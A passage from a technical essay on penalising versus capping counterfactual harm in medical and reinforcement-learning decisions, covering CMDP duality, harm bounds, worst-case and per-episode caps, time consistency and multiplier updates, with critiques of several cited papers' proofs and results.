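Richens and colleagues prove that the expected utility an action adds over the reference equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, where both are counterfactual. Ordinary utility maximisation therefore already counts harm, with the same weight as benefit. Their harm-penalised utility subtracts it again with a weight β:

V = U − βh

Here U is the patient's utility and h is the harm, measured in utility. An action is better than the reference only if its expected benefit exceeds (1 + β) times its expected harm.

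Any positive weight β favours treatment 1 over treatment 2. If treatment 1 had a survival rate of 79 percent, a weight above 0.1 would still favour it, even though one more patient in every hundred would die. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would reject that choice, but it might be acceptable to someone who thinks a doctor has a stronger duty not to kill than to save. The mathematics doesn't settle this disagreement, but β shows how many extra deaths a hospital would accept to avoid causing harm.

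Harm aversion differs from the more familiar aversion to variance. In another example by Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return chooses K = 20. One that subtracts a multiple of the variance never makes the trade, even though the trade can only help Alice, because it penalises risk that was there before it acted. With a variance weight of 0.004, cancelling scores 80, the trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, and the best multiple scores 62.5.

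An assistant that subtracts weighted harm from expected return, measuring harm against leaving the investment alone, chooses either K = 20 or the trade. Each extra unit of K adds $100 of expected return and about $8.33 of expected harm, so the choice switches at a weight of about 12. No weight makes the assistant choose a moderate multiple, but under a harm budget of $50, an assistant that must pick a single action chooses K = 7. Deterministic treatment rules produce the same mismatch between budgets and weights.

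Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to doses of the drug aripiprazole, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a penalty weight of 100 reduced the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2 percent of the effect halved the harm, and giving up 2 percent removed 90 percent of it. Near the most effective dose, the effect hardly changes with the dose, so the first reductions in harm sacrifice little of the effect. These figures depend on the model's assumption about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

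A designer might try to avoid counterfactuals by penalising a death after treatment 2 more heavily than a death after treatment 1. This can work as long as the treatments keep the same effects. But Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the patient's utility, every objective based only on actual outcomes fails after some change in those effects, though they don't prove that such a change is likely. Even if the agent retrains after the change, the objective can favour an action that causes more harm than an alternative with at least as much expected utility.

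### What a trial cannot reveal

A randomised trial shows how many patients recover with and without a treatment, but never both outcomes for one patient. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website where half of users click when shown the old design and half click when shown the new one. The new design may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have led half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop. Kallus proves that even unlimited data can determine the share harmed only if, for almost everyone whose treatment changes, the outcome under one of the two options is certain given what is known about that person.

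Data can still put limits on the share of patients harmed by treatment. Let μ₀ be the probability of recovery without treatment and μ₁ the probability with it. The share harmed is then at least max(0, μ₀ − μ₁) and at most min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁). The upper limit holds because everyone harmed belongs both to the group who would recover without treatment and to the group who wouldn't recover with it, so they can't outnumber either group. Kallus proves that no tighter limits are possible without further assumptions. Calculating the limits separately for different types of patient and averaging them can narrow the range.

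For treatments 1 and 2, the recovery rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the harm rate is between 0 and 0.2. The two treatments would produce identical trial results, even though one harms nobody and the other harms 10 percent of patients. Similarly, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer of an AI agent's behaviour can only bound how much counterfactual harm the agent expects to cause.

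One way to fill the gap is to assume a correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment. For outcomes of 0 or 1, Wu and colleagues write the harm rate as

μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ √( μ₀(1 − μ₀) μ₁(1 − μ₁) )

For the disease above, this is 0.1 − 0.2ρ, and ρ can range from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose a hospital can't tell its patients apart in advance and allows 5 harmed patients per hundred. The table shows what the hospital should do under different assumptions.

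| Assumed ρ | Harmed per 100 treated | Share treated under the budget | Extra survivors per 100 patients | Weights that favour treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | All | 30 | Any |
| 0.25 | 5 | All | 30 | Below 6 |
| 0 | 10 | Half | 15 | Below 3 |
| −0.5 | 20 | A quarter | 7.5 | Below 1.5 |

Every row fits the same trial data. With a weight of 2, the hospital treats everyone in the first three rows and nobody in the last. Choosing a budget or weight therefore includes choosing ρ, which can matter as much as the value of the budget or weight. Wu and colleagues consider a positive correlation plausible in medicine, because patients in better health tend to do better with or without treatment. In this example, a positive correlation would limit harm to 10 per hundred.

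### A penalty on the harm rate over many steps

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to a series of decisions. At each step t, they replace the outcome with the utility

R_t(a) = Y_t(a) − β · HR(X_t; a, a′)

where X_t is the patient's state. Maximising the discounted sum of these utilities is the penalised problem, with the harm rate as the harm signal.

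Their first example has four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but half of the surgeries leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total to 18 + 11 = 29 and the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4. The second round of surgery adds 1 unit of outcome and harms two patients, so any penalty weight above 1/2 per harmed patient rules it out.

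This definition applies to one step at a time, so a drug that makes a patient worse this month but much better next year counts as harmful, and one that helps now but does damage later may not. Its mathematical advantage is that the harm rate depends only on the current state and action, so the rate can serve as the harm signal of a CMDP, and the results on strong duality and mixing apply.

The method has two stages and needs only recorded data. The first stage estimates the mean outcome r(x, a) and the standard deviation σ(x, a) for each action in each state. If a patient's outcomes under the two actions are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the harm rate is

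HR(x; a, a′) = Φ( (r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / s )

s² = σ(x, a)² + σ(x, a′)² − 2ρ σ(x, a) σ(x, a′)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The method then subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome.

The second stage runs fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm, on the adjusted data. It starts with a guess at the long-run value of each action in each state. For every record, it adds the adjusted outcome to the discounted value of the best next action, then fits a new guess to these sums. After enough rounds, the policy picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

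In this normal model, a higher ρ can raise or lower the harm rate. Suppose both standard deviations are 1. If the action is better than the reference by 1 on average, the harm rate falls from 24 percent at ρ = 0 to 16 percent at ρ = 0.5 and zero at ρ = 1. If the action is worse by 1 on average, the harm rate rises from 76 to 84 to 100 percent at the same values of ρ. Assuming a low correlation is therefore cautious for the harm value, which never rises with ρ, but not always for the harm rate.

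### The two error bounds

Li and colleagues first bound the regret, which is how far the learned policy's penalised score falls short of the best possible. Their bound is the sum of three errors, which come from estimating the harm rates, fitting the values to n records, and the initial guess. The fitting error shrinks like log(n)/√n, and the error from the initial guess shrinks by the factor γ in each round. The error from the harm rates should grow with β, since the method multiplies every error in the harm rate by β, but the printed bound omits this factor.

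A second bound limits the difference in expected harm between the learned policy and the exact maximiser. It needs a "margin condition", which says that the best action is rarely only slightly better than the next best. If Δ is the difference in value between them, the condition is P(0 < Δ < t) ≤ Ctᵠ for every t > 0 and some positive C and q. With a regret of at most R, the printed bound is

|J_H(π*) − J_H(π̂)| ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) (C + 1) ((1 − γ)R)^(q/(q+1))

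where π* is the exact maximiser and π̂ the learned policy. The proof drops a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

Ties are a more serious problem. The margin condition restricts only differences above zero, so it allows exact ties, but the proof ignores them. At a weight of 4, the hospital has zero regret whether it treats A alone or both A and B. The bound would then require the two policies to cause the same harm, but one harms 4 patients and the other 10. The result holds only if ties have probability zero. Even then, it only keeps harm close to the exact maximiser's, which may be more than the designer will accept.

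### Matching the weight to a budget

To connect the two formulations, Li and colleagues state in Proposition S1 that the penalised policy π* also solves the capped problem if the budget is

δ = J_HR(π*)

where J_HR is the expected discounted sum of harm rates. This is correct, and it follows directly from Everett's theorem.

The printed proof takes a different route and doesn't establish the result. It begins with the claim that the best capped policy must use the whole budget, since otherwise some patients could gain from a more aggressive treatment. That isn't true of every budget, as the hospital can't use up a budget of 15. In a problem with many steps, a more aggressive treatment also changes which states patients reach later, so one can't add it for some patients and leave everything else unchanged.

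The proof then introduces a multiplier and sets it equal to β. Its last line maximises J_Y − βJ_HR among policies whose harm is exactly δ. For those policies, βJ_HR is the constant βδ, so the line is true for every β, including wrong ones. The proof never justifies dropping the constraint, which is the step that matters.

The proposition gives a matching budget for a chosen weight, but designers usually have a budget and need a weight. It doesn't guarantee that such a weight exists, or that a policy found with it stays within the budget.

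For a single decision, Wu and colleagues do start from the budget. They treat a patient with characteristics x if

τ(x) − β* · HR(x) > 0

where τ(x) is the average effect of treatment for such patients, and they choose β* so that expected harm equals the budget. If treating everyone with a positive average effect already stays within the budget, β* is zero. Such a β* may not exist when many patients have the same ratio of effect to harm, as in the hospital's group B. Wu and colleagues rule out such cases through smoothness conditions when they analyse their estimates, but the theorem itself doesn't state them.

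They also relate β to an objective that adds w₁ for each patient helped and subtracts w₂ for each patient harmed. Their printed conversion, β = w₂/(w₁ − w₂), is wrong. Because the average effect is the share helped minus the share harmed, the correct conversion is β = w₂/w₁ − 1. A hospital that weights a harm three times as heavily as a benefit therefore has a β of 2.

### The HIV results

Li and colleagues tested their method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, measured monthly for 60 months. They grouped the drugs into four treatments and used one as the reference. The recorded treatments had an average outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383, while randomly chosen treatments had 3.360 and 0.339. A policy trained without a penalty had an average outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268.

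The table gives the results for the penalised policies. The fifth column shows the outcome lost per unit of harm avoided when the weight is raised from the next lower value, starting from the policy without a penalty. If each policy exactly maximises its penalised objective, this ratio lies between the two weights.

| ρ | β | Outcome | Harm rate | Outcome lost per unit of harm avoided | Range for exact maximisers |
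|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 | 5.1 | 0 to 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 | 5.2 | 3 to 5 |
| 0 | 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 | 1.1 | 5 to 7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.317 | 0.126 | 5.3 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.085 | 0.109 | 13.6 | 3 to 5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4.901 | 0.065 | 4.2 | 5 to 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.701 | 0.130 | 2.6 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.246 | 0.113 | 26.8 | 3 to 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5.066 | 0.077 | 5.0 | 5 to 7 |

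Only two of the nine ratios are within range. The largest mean little, because they divide by a difference in harm of only 0.017. The first row is harder to dismiss, because by the reported figures, the policy trained without a penalty scores higher on the harm-averse objective than the policy trained on that objective. At a weight of 3, the policy trained without a penalty scores 6.063 − 3 × 0.268 = 5.26, while the policy trained with that penalty scores 5.324 − 3 × 0.122 = 4.96.

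Estimation error, imperfect training and discounting are possible causes. Training used a discount factor of 0.9, while the reported figures weight every month equally. In addition, the evaluation adjusts each monthly record only for the probability of that month's treatment, so it averages over the states patients reached under their recorded treatment, not the states they would reach under the new policy.

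The harm rates of the three comparison policies do not change with ρ, to three decimal places, although the formula depends on ρ. The rate of 0.268 may therefore be valid for only one of the three correlations, which would make the comparison with the penalised policies unreliable for the other two, possibly including the one where the ratio is 2.6.

The results support the claim that the penalty lowers estimated harm. Compared with no penalty, a weight of 5 lowers the harm rate by 70 percent at ρ = 0 and by almost 60 percent at the other two correlations. It also lowers the outcome by 13 to 16 percent. But the table can't be relied on to match a weight to a budget, because the policies don't appear to lie on the trade-off curve.

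### Falling reward at constant harm

Li and colleagues also ran simulations with known equations. In the linear one, the outcome is 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.6AX plus noise, where X is the patient's state and A is 1 for treatment and 0 for the reference. The supplementary results for different weights are:

| Weight β | Discounted reward | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
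| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

When the penalty weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward falls by 43 percent but the reported harm stays the same. At 0.9, the reward is well below the 1.548 earned by choosing treatments at random.

The harm may be constant because the penalty acts on the harm rate, while the table reports the size of the harm. The simulation sets ρ = 1, so a patient's two outcomes share the same noise, and treatment harms the patient exactly when X is positive. The penalty for treating such a patient is β, however much worse the treatment makes them. A higher β can therefore prevent many tiny harms without visibly changing the total harm.

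Another possible reason is the formula for average harm. As printed, it adds up Y(0) − Y(1) wherever this is positive, even for patients the policy doesn't treat. If the code did the same, a policy that never treated anyone would still appear to cause harm, and no weight could reduce the figure to zero.

Neither reason explains why the reward falls so far. A policy that treats patients exactly when X is negative harms nobody, and its expected outcome is at least 0.3 at every step. Over twenty steps with γ = 0.9, this totals at least 2.6, which is more than the reward of any policy in the table. This policy incurs no penalty at any weight, so an exact maximiser would score at least as well, and its reward could not fall close to 0.981. The fall must therefore come from estimation, training or the way the reward was measured, rather than from reducing harm.

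The weights in the main text don't match this table either. The main comparison for the linear simulation gives β as 0.5, but the table lists its reward of 2.264 and harm of 0.070 under β = 0.1. A reader who chose 0.5 based on the main text would expect to lose 2 percent of the reward instead of the 26 percent shown in the table.

The nonlinear simulation behaved more as expected. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered the reward from 3.741 to 3.380 and the average harm from 0.067 to 0.035.

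### Budgets for worst-case harm

A designer can avoid assuming a value for ρ by capping the largest harm consistent with the data. For outcomes of 0 or 1, Wu and colleagues replace the unknown harm rate with Kallus's upper limit, min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁), and solve the capped problem as before. If the estimates of μ₀ and μ₁ are accurate, the true harm is then within the budget whatever the correlation. The matching penalised problem maximises the lowest score across all harm rates consistent with the data.

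The policy gives up some benefit for this protection. The upper limit equals the true harm rate only if a group of similar patients includes nobody who would recover both with and without treatment, or nobody who would fail to recover in either case. Wu and colleagues consider this rare, so a hospital that caps worst-case harm will usually leave part of its harm budget unused.

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, give a rule that works for every budget, including those that require mixing. They measure harm against each patient's current treatment, so stopping a drug can count as harm too. With two treatments, each group gets a priority score:

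Λ(x) = average gain from switching / worst-case expected harm from switching

The rule switches every group with a score above a threshold λ*, which is the multiplier, and no group with a score below it. The multiplier alone doesn't determine how many patients switch in a group exactly at the threshold, so each of them switches with probability α*. If the hospital's harm figures were worst-case figures, a budget of 7 would give λ* = 4 and α* = 1/2, and the rule would treat all of group A and half of group B.

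Assumptions about the correlation between potential outcomes can change which group has priority, even when the outcome data are the same. In a numerical example by Scauda and colleagues, switching to the best treatment raises one group's chance of a good outcome from 15 to 65 percent and another's from 65 to 95 percent. Each group's score is its gain divided by its worst-case harm. With no assumption about the correlation, the scores are 0.5/0.15 = 3.3 and 0.3/0.05 = 6, so the second group has priority. If the correlation can't be negative, the worst-case harm is μ₀(1 − μ₁) and the scores become 9.5 and 9.2, so the first group has priority.

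Both papers assume that the designer knows the chances of recovery or can estimate them well. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) avoids this assumption for randomised experiments. Its method calculates a p-value for the possibility that treatment would harm a new patient, and treats the patient only if the p-value is at most the budget. Harm can't be observed directly, so the method uses outcomes that can be seen in one arm of the experiment as stand-ins.

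With a budget of 0.05, the probability that the next patient is harmed is at most 5 percent for any sample size, even if the outcome model is wrong. This probability is an average over possible experiments, so the rule learned from any one experiment may exceed the budget. If the outcome model is accurate and the sample is large, the method comes close to the best benefit possible under a cap on worst-case harm.

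All three methods cover a single decision. When each outcome is 0 or 1, the step-by-step definition used by Li and colleagues can extend worst-case budgets to many steps. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of a good outcome after action a in state x, and let a′ be the reference action. The designer can use min(μ(x, a′), 1 − μ(x, a)) as the harm signal in an ordinary CMDP, setting it to zero when a = a′. Any policy that meets the budget with this signal also meets it with the true harm rate, however the outcomes of the two actions are correlated.

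## Caps on single episodes, single states and rare outcomes

Every budget so far has limited average harm. With a budget of 7, the hospital may toss one coin for each cohort of sixty patients to decide whether to treat all of group B, so half of the cohorts have an expected harm of 10.

A cap on average harm also lets an agent offset more harm to one person, or at one moment, with less harm to others or at other times. A robot that drives carefully for most of a run can drive recklessly at the end and still meet the cap.

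Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language-model agents to finish tasks within a stated number of steps, tokens or calls to other software. They warn that a cap on expected cost can hide frequent violations, but they don't measure how often this happens. In a hypothetical case, an agent with a budget of 20 steps uses 10 steps on four tasks out of ten and 26 on the other six. Its average of 19.6 steps is within budget, but it exceeds the budget on 60 percent of its tasks.

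### A cap on every episode

A per-episode cap requires the total harm of an episode to stay within δ with probability one:

P( h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … ≤ δ ) = 1

Suppose the hospital may not harm more than 7 patients in any cohort. It treats patients one at a time and learns at once whether each treatment caused harm. Under the best policy, the hospital treats group A, then B, then C, and stops as soon as it has harmed 7 patients. The average benefit is 51.3 units, only 0.7 less than when the limit of 7 applies to average harm.

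If the hospital learns about harm only after the last treatment, it can't safely treat more than seven patients. It would choose all seven from group A, and the benefit would fall to 14. So how much benefit a per-episode cap takes away depends heavily on how soon the hospital can observe harm. Counterfactual harm can never be observed in a single patient, so the stopping rule can't use it.

No weight on expected harm gives the same policy as the stopping rule. With a weight below 10, the hospital treats everyone in group A, however many patients it has already harmed, but the stopping rule leaves someone in group A untreated in about 7 percent of cohorts. With a weight of 10 or more, the hospital treats nobody in group B, while the stopping rule usually treats some of that group.

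The rule needs the remaining budget as part of the state. The budget starts at 7 and drops by 1 with each harmed patient. If the designer forbids every action that could take it below zero, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP that needs no cap or multiplier. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) proves that, for a controller of this kind, the budget never becomes negative and the usual recursive equation for action values has exactly one solution. The drawback is a larger state space, since the agent needs a decision for every combination of situation and remaining budget.

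Showing an agent its remaining budget doesn't guarantee that it will stay within it. Lamb and colleagues told their agents the total and remaining budget at every turn. Before training, the larger of their two models completed only 37 percent of tasks within a budget of 36 steps. Training with penalties for overspending helped a lot, but no method stayed within every budget. They conclude that a strict limit needs an external cutoff.

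A limit for each episode can also make agents cautious about the wrong actions. In a simulation in *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), limiting the estimated risk per run raised the share of harmful runs from 7.02 to 11.82 percent with the same amount of computation. This happened because agents that had used up their limit directed scrutiny to low-risk actions late in the run.

The two caps can be equivalent when they apply to long-run averages. A hospital that alternates between treating A alone in one cohort and treating A and B in the next meets both, because its average harm per cohort approaches 7 with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, report that the two kinds of cap are equivalent for certain classes of problem but lead to different optimal policies in many others. They can differ when a process can get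 stuck in one of several separate groups of states, because a bad start then affects the average forever.

### The randomisation gap

*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) compares per-episode and average budgets for a doctor who orders diagnostic tests. The budget B is in dollars, and the benefit is information about the diagnosis. Let V_hard be the best value when the tests for each patient must cost at most B, and V_exp the best value when only the average cost per patient must be at most B. Strong duality holds for V_exp, but not in general for V_hard.

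If the doctor chooses the list of tests in advance, Bingham proves that

0 ≤ V_exp − V_hard ≤ λ*(c₂ − c₁)

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs at the corners of the trade-off curve on either side of B, and λ* is the slope between them. V_hard can't be larger, because a policy that stays within the budget for every patient also does so on average.

This applies to the hospital if we treat each group's harm as fixed, like the price of a test. With a budget of 7, the randomisation gap is 8, the same as the duality gap for deterministic policies, because the per-episode cap rules out the mixture that includes treating both A and B. The bound is 4 × (10 − 4) = 24.

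Bingham's proof supports a tighter bound, λ*(B − c₁), which is 12 here, because the policy at the lower corner is always within budget and moving from there to B can add at most λ* per unit of budget. This tighter bound vanishes only when B is at a corner. Bingham instead says that the printed bound vanishes whenever B equals an achievable cost, which is wrong. For example, treating A and C has a cost of exactly 6, but the gap at a budget of 6 is still 48 − 44 = 4.

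A weight can still be useful under a per-episode cap. Bingham studies a rule that considers only tests that fit the remaining budget, picks the one with the highest expected information minus λ times its cost, and stops when no test scores above zero. The rule's value falls short of V_hard by at most λ times the average unspent budget, plus the gap between the rule's penalised score and the best achievable one. This gap was zero in 97 percent of the small, unequal-cost problems that Bingham could solve exactly. It was impossible to compute for a diagnosis task based on 202,971 hospital admissions, so the bound gives no numerical guarantee for that task.

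### A cap in every state

A state-wise cap limits expected harm separately for each possible starting state s:

J_H(π | s) ≤ d(s) for every s

Suppose the hospital may not expose any patient to an expected harm above 0.15. It then treats patients in group A with probability 3/4, patients in B with probability 1/2 and everyone in C. The total harm is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 and the benefit is 30 + 12 + 4 = 46. An overall budget of 8 would allow a benefit of 56, so spreading the risk reduces the benefit by 10.

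No single weight can match this policy, because randomising in group A is optimal only at a weight of 10 and randomising in group B only at a weight of 4. Separate weights of 10, 4 and 0 for the three groups can match it, although solvers still have to break ties correctly. Strong duality holds without any change to the state, because the constraints are still caps on expected sums, with three caps instead of one.

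A robot with continuous states would need infinitely many penalty weights, or multipliers, one for each state. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a second neural network that takes a state and outputs its multiplier. Their robot must never enter an unsafe region, whatever state it starts in. They argue that a single multiplier makes the policy too cautious in safe areas and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones.

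That plausibly describes training, but in principle a limit of zero doesn't need separate weights. If the harm signal counts unsafe steps, its average over the starting states is zero only if it is zero for each of them. In a finite problem where some policy is safe from every starting state, a single large enough weight therefore rules out all violations. Separate weights are needed when the limits are above zero, as in the hospital.

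Multiplier networks are also hard to train because a change in one state's multiplier spreads to neighbouring states. Zhang and colleagues reduce the resulting swings by adding a squared penalty and fitting the network to a calculated target for each state.

### A cap on the chance of any harm

Some designers care most about whether an episode includes any harm at all. They can set a limit ε on the probability:

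P( h_t > 0 at some step t ) ≤ ε

A cap on the chance of any harm can reverse the ranking that a penalty on expected harm gives two policies. Suppose the first policy causes five harms in 10 percent of its episodes, for an expected harm of 0.5, and the second causes one harm in 40 percent of its episodes, for an expected harm of 0.4. If both bring the same benefit, the second scores higher under any positive penalty weight on expected harm, but a 20 percent cap on the chance of any harm permits only the first.

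Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, turn this cap back into an expected sum, even for episodes that never end. They add a flag to the state that stays at 1 until something goes wrong, and another flag, ψ, that equals 1 only at the step of the first violation. The sum of ψ over an episode is 1 if there is a violation and 0 otherwise, so

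P( any violation ) = E[ ψ₀ + ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … ]

Strong duality provably holds for the enlarged problem if some policy is strictly feasible. A weight on the first violation can therefore reach the right value, while a weight on all violations may not. The enlarged problem's state also tracks the discount, because the main objective discounts later steps and the probability doesn't. An older approach gives each step its own share of ε, which makes the agent too cautious because the summed risks of the steps can exceed the chance of at least one violation.

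Over an infinite horizon, a constant 1 percent risk at every step makes a violation certain, so the risk has to shrink over time to meet the cap. The cap also doesn't cover what happens after the first violation. An agent trained only on ψ has no reason to avoid further harm once it has done some, so a designer who cares about repeated harm has to penalize it separately.

Cordiano and colleagues also state that their algorithm, which adjusts the multiplier step by step, ends with a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the cap. The proof assumes that the probability of a violation converges along with the multiplier, but this can fail when two policies tie at λ*, as they do for the hospital with a budget of 7. Suppose a robot can take a short route with a 20 percent chance of collision or a safe route that is 1 unit longer, and the cap ε is 10 percent. The best policy takes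 each route half of the time, so no deterministic policy is optimal under the cap.

Lamb and colleagues also cap a probability, but of overspending rather than harm. They set a separate limit for each budget, because an agent could otherwise overspend often on tight budgets and compensate by rarely overspending on generous ones. The penalised reward subtracts a penalty from every episode that goes over budget. With this penalty alone, the share of tasks that agents completed within budget was on average 7.46 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. Adding a penalty for the size of the overspend reduced the gap to 2.92 points.

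### A cap on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share α of outcomes, so with α = 0.1 it is the average harm in the worst tenth of episodes. In the hospital with a budget of 7, tossing a separate coin for each patient in B gives an average of about 11 harmed patients in the worst tenth of cohorts, compared with about 14 if the hospital tosses one coin for the whole group. A cap of 12 on CVaR allows only the policy with separate coins, while a penalty on expected harm gives both policies the same score at any weight.

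For a total harm Z, a standard formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = minimum over η of η + E[ max(0, Z − η) ] / α

For a fixed threshold η, this counts only the harm above η. If the state includes the harm so far, that excess can be counted at the end of the episode. The cap is then an ordinary limit on an expected sum, and strong duality holds for that threshold under the usual conditions. The designer still has to search for the right threshold, which depends on the policy.

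If the penalty applies to CVaR itself, a penalty and a cap can lead to different policies even when the agent randomises freely. Suppose one policy always produces 10 units of benefit and 10 of harm, while another produces neither. The cap limits average harm in the worst half of episodes to 5. If the agent chooses the harmful policy with probability p, that average is 20p for p up to 1/2. The best choice under the cap is therefore p = 1/4, which gives an average benefit of 2.5.

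With a weight β on CVaR, the best score is 10 − 10β if β is below 1, from always choosing the harmful policy, and zero if β is 1 or more. Adding 5β gives an upper limit on the reward achievable under the cap. This limit is lowest at β = 1, where it equals 5. The best reward under the cap is 2.5, so the duality gap is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If the designer fixes the threshold at η = 0, the capped quantity becomes twice the expected harm and the gap disappears.

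### Replanning midway

With a fixed penalty weight, the agent faces an ordinary MDP. By Bellman's principle, a policy that is optimal from the start is still optimal from every state the agent reaches. A planner who stops midway and solves the problem again with the same weight therefore has no reason to change the policy. Economists call this time consistency.

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a cap on expected frequencies can violate Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through his example. With probability 1/2, a process enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20 percent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the planner chooses between action a, which earns $10 per step, and action b, which earns $20 per step but leads to bad states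 10 percent of the time. The cap on the average time in bad states is 12.5 percent.

When the planner decides at the start, choosing b at y would mean spending an average of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 percent of the time in bad states. This exceeds the cap, so the planner has to choose a. But if the planner applies the same cap again after reaching y, b gives only 10 percent, which is within the cap, so the planner switches to b. If planners always do this, the overall average is 15 percent and the original cap is violated. With a fixed weight, b has the same advantage over a whether the planner compares them at the start or at y.

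Chong and colleagues reply that the planner should use a tighter cap at y. The other region accounts for 0.5 × 20 = 10 of the 12.5 points, which leaves 2.5 points, or 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 percent of the time once the process has reached y. Action a is optimal under that cap. They also prove that if a multiplier satisfies their optimality conditions at the start, it satisfies the corresponding Bellman equation at every state the policy can reach. So a planner can keep the multiplier and change the cap, although at a tie the multiplier alone doesn't determine the action.

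The tighter cap is the original budget minus the expected harm so far, not the actual harm. Suppose the hospital treats group A on Monday and group B on Tuesday, with an average budget of 7 and an expected harm of 4 on Monday. The original plan remains optimal on Tuesday under a budget of 7 − 4 = 3, whether Monday's treatment harmed one patient or eight. A per-episode cap would subtract the actual harm instead.

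Letting a decision at y depend on a region the process can no longer enter may seem odd. Chong and colleagues take this objection seriously and give a more troubling example. A person wants to limit the average share of time spent broke to 30 percent. If they don't win the lottery and don't buy a yacht, they are broke 20 percent of the time. The unused 10 percentage points all go to the unlikely case in which they win. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, the cap puts no limit on how recklessly a winner may spend.

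Haviv prefers a cap on every run, because a policy that meets such a cap from the start also meets it from every state it reaches. This fixes the lottery example, but it leaves no feasible policy in his own example, where half of all runs spend 20 percent of their time in bad states whatever the planner does. Chong and colleagues recommend capping only what decisions can affect. If the cap excludes the unavoidable region, b is the right choice both at the start and at y. That makes sense if the cap is meant to cover only what the planner is responsible for, and definitions of counterfactual harm have a similar exclusion. But if the cap is meant to limit people's total exposure, b still exposes them to 15 percent instead of 12.5.

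In *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) attribute time-inconsistent plans to information missing from the state. They show that plans become time-consistent again if the state also includes the probability distribution over all the situations the process could be in, but admit that this is usually too much information to compute with. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead adds a "risk-to-go" to the state, for risk measures that are themselves time-consistent.

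A single number can also carry an average budget forward. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) updates the budget after each step by the rule

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a))/γ

Here Q(s, a) is the lowest expected harm possible after taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is the lowest possible from the next state s′. The agent may take only actions with Q(s, a) ≤ δ. The budget for each next state is the expected harm that can't be avoided from there, plus the spare budget. The average of γδ′ over the possible next states equals δ minus the expected harm of the current step, so the policy stays within the original budget. But every next state gets the same spare amount, even if extra harm would bring far more benefit in one than in the others. The rule can therefore miss the best capped policy, which can divide the spare budget unequally.

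## Training with an adaptive multiplier

Most algorithms for capped problems search for λ* while the policy is still learning. The standard algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy on J_Y − λJ_H at the current λ.
2. Run the policy and measure its expected harm.
3. Raise λ if harm is above δ and lower it if harm is below δ.

The rule for the third step is

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_H − δ))

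where η is a step size. The slope of the upper limit D(λ) is δ minus the harm of the best policy at λ, so this rule moves λ downhill towards the lowest limit. Optimisers call λ the dual variable. They speak of a dual method if the first step finds the best policy for each λ, and of a primal-dual method if it only improves the policy a little.

Suppose the hospital has a budget of 7 and a step size of 0.1, and starts at λ = 3.9:

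| Round | λ | Groups treated | Expected harm | Benefit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | A and B | 10 | 64 | 3.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | A | 4 | 40 | 4.2 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.9 |
| 3 | 3.9 | A and B | 10 | 64 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4.2 | A | 4 | 40 | 3.9 |

This alternation continues forever. Harm averages 7 and benefit averages 52, which is the best possible within the budget, but no single round has a policy with these values. A smaller step size doesn't stop the alternation. With a step of 0.01, λ ends up alternating between 3.99 and 4.02, and harm still alternates between 10 and 4.

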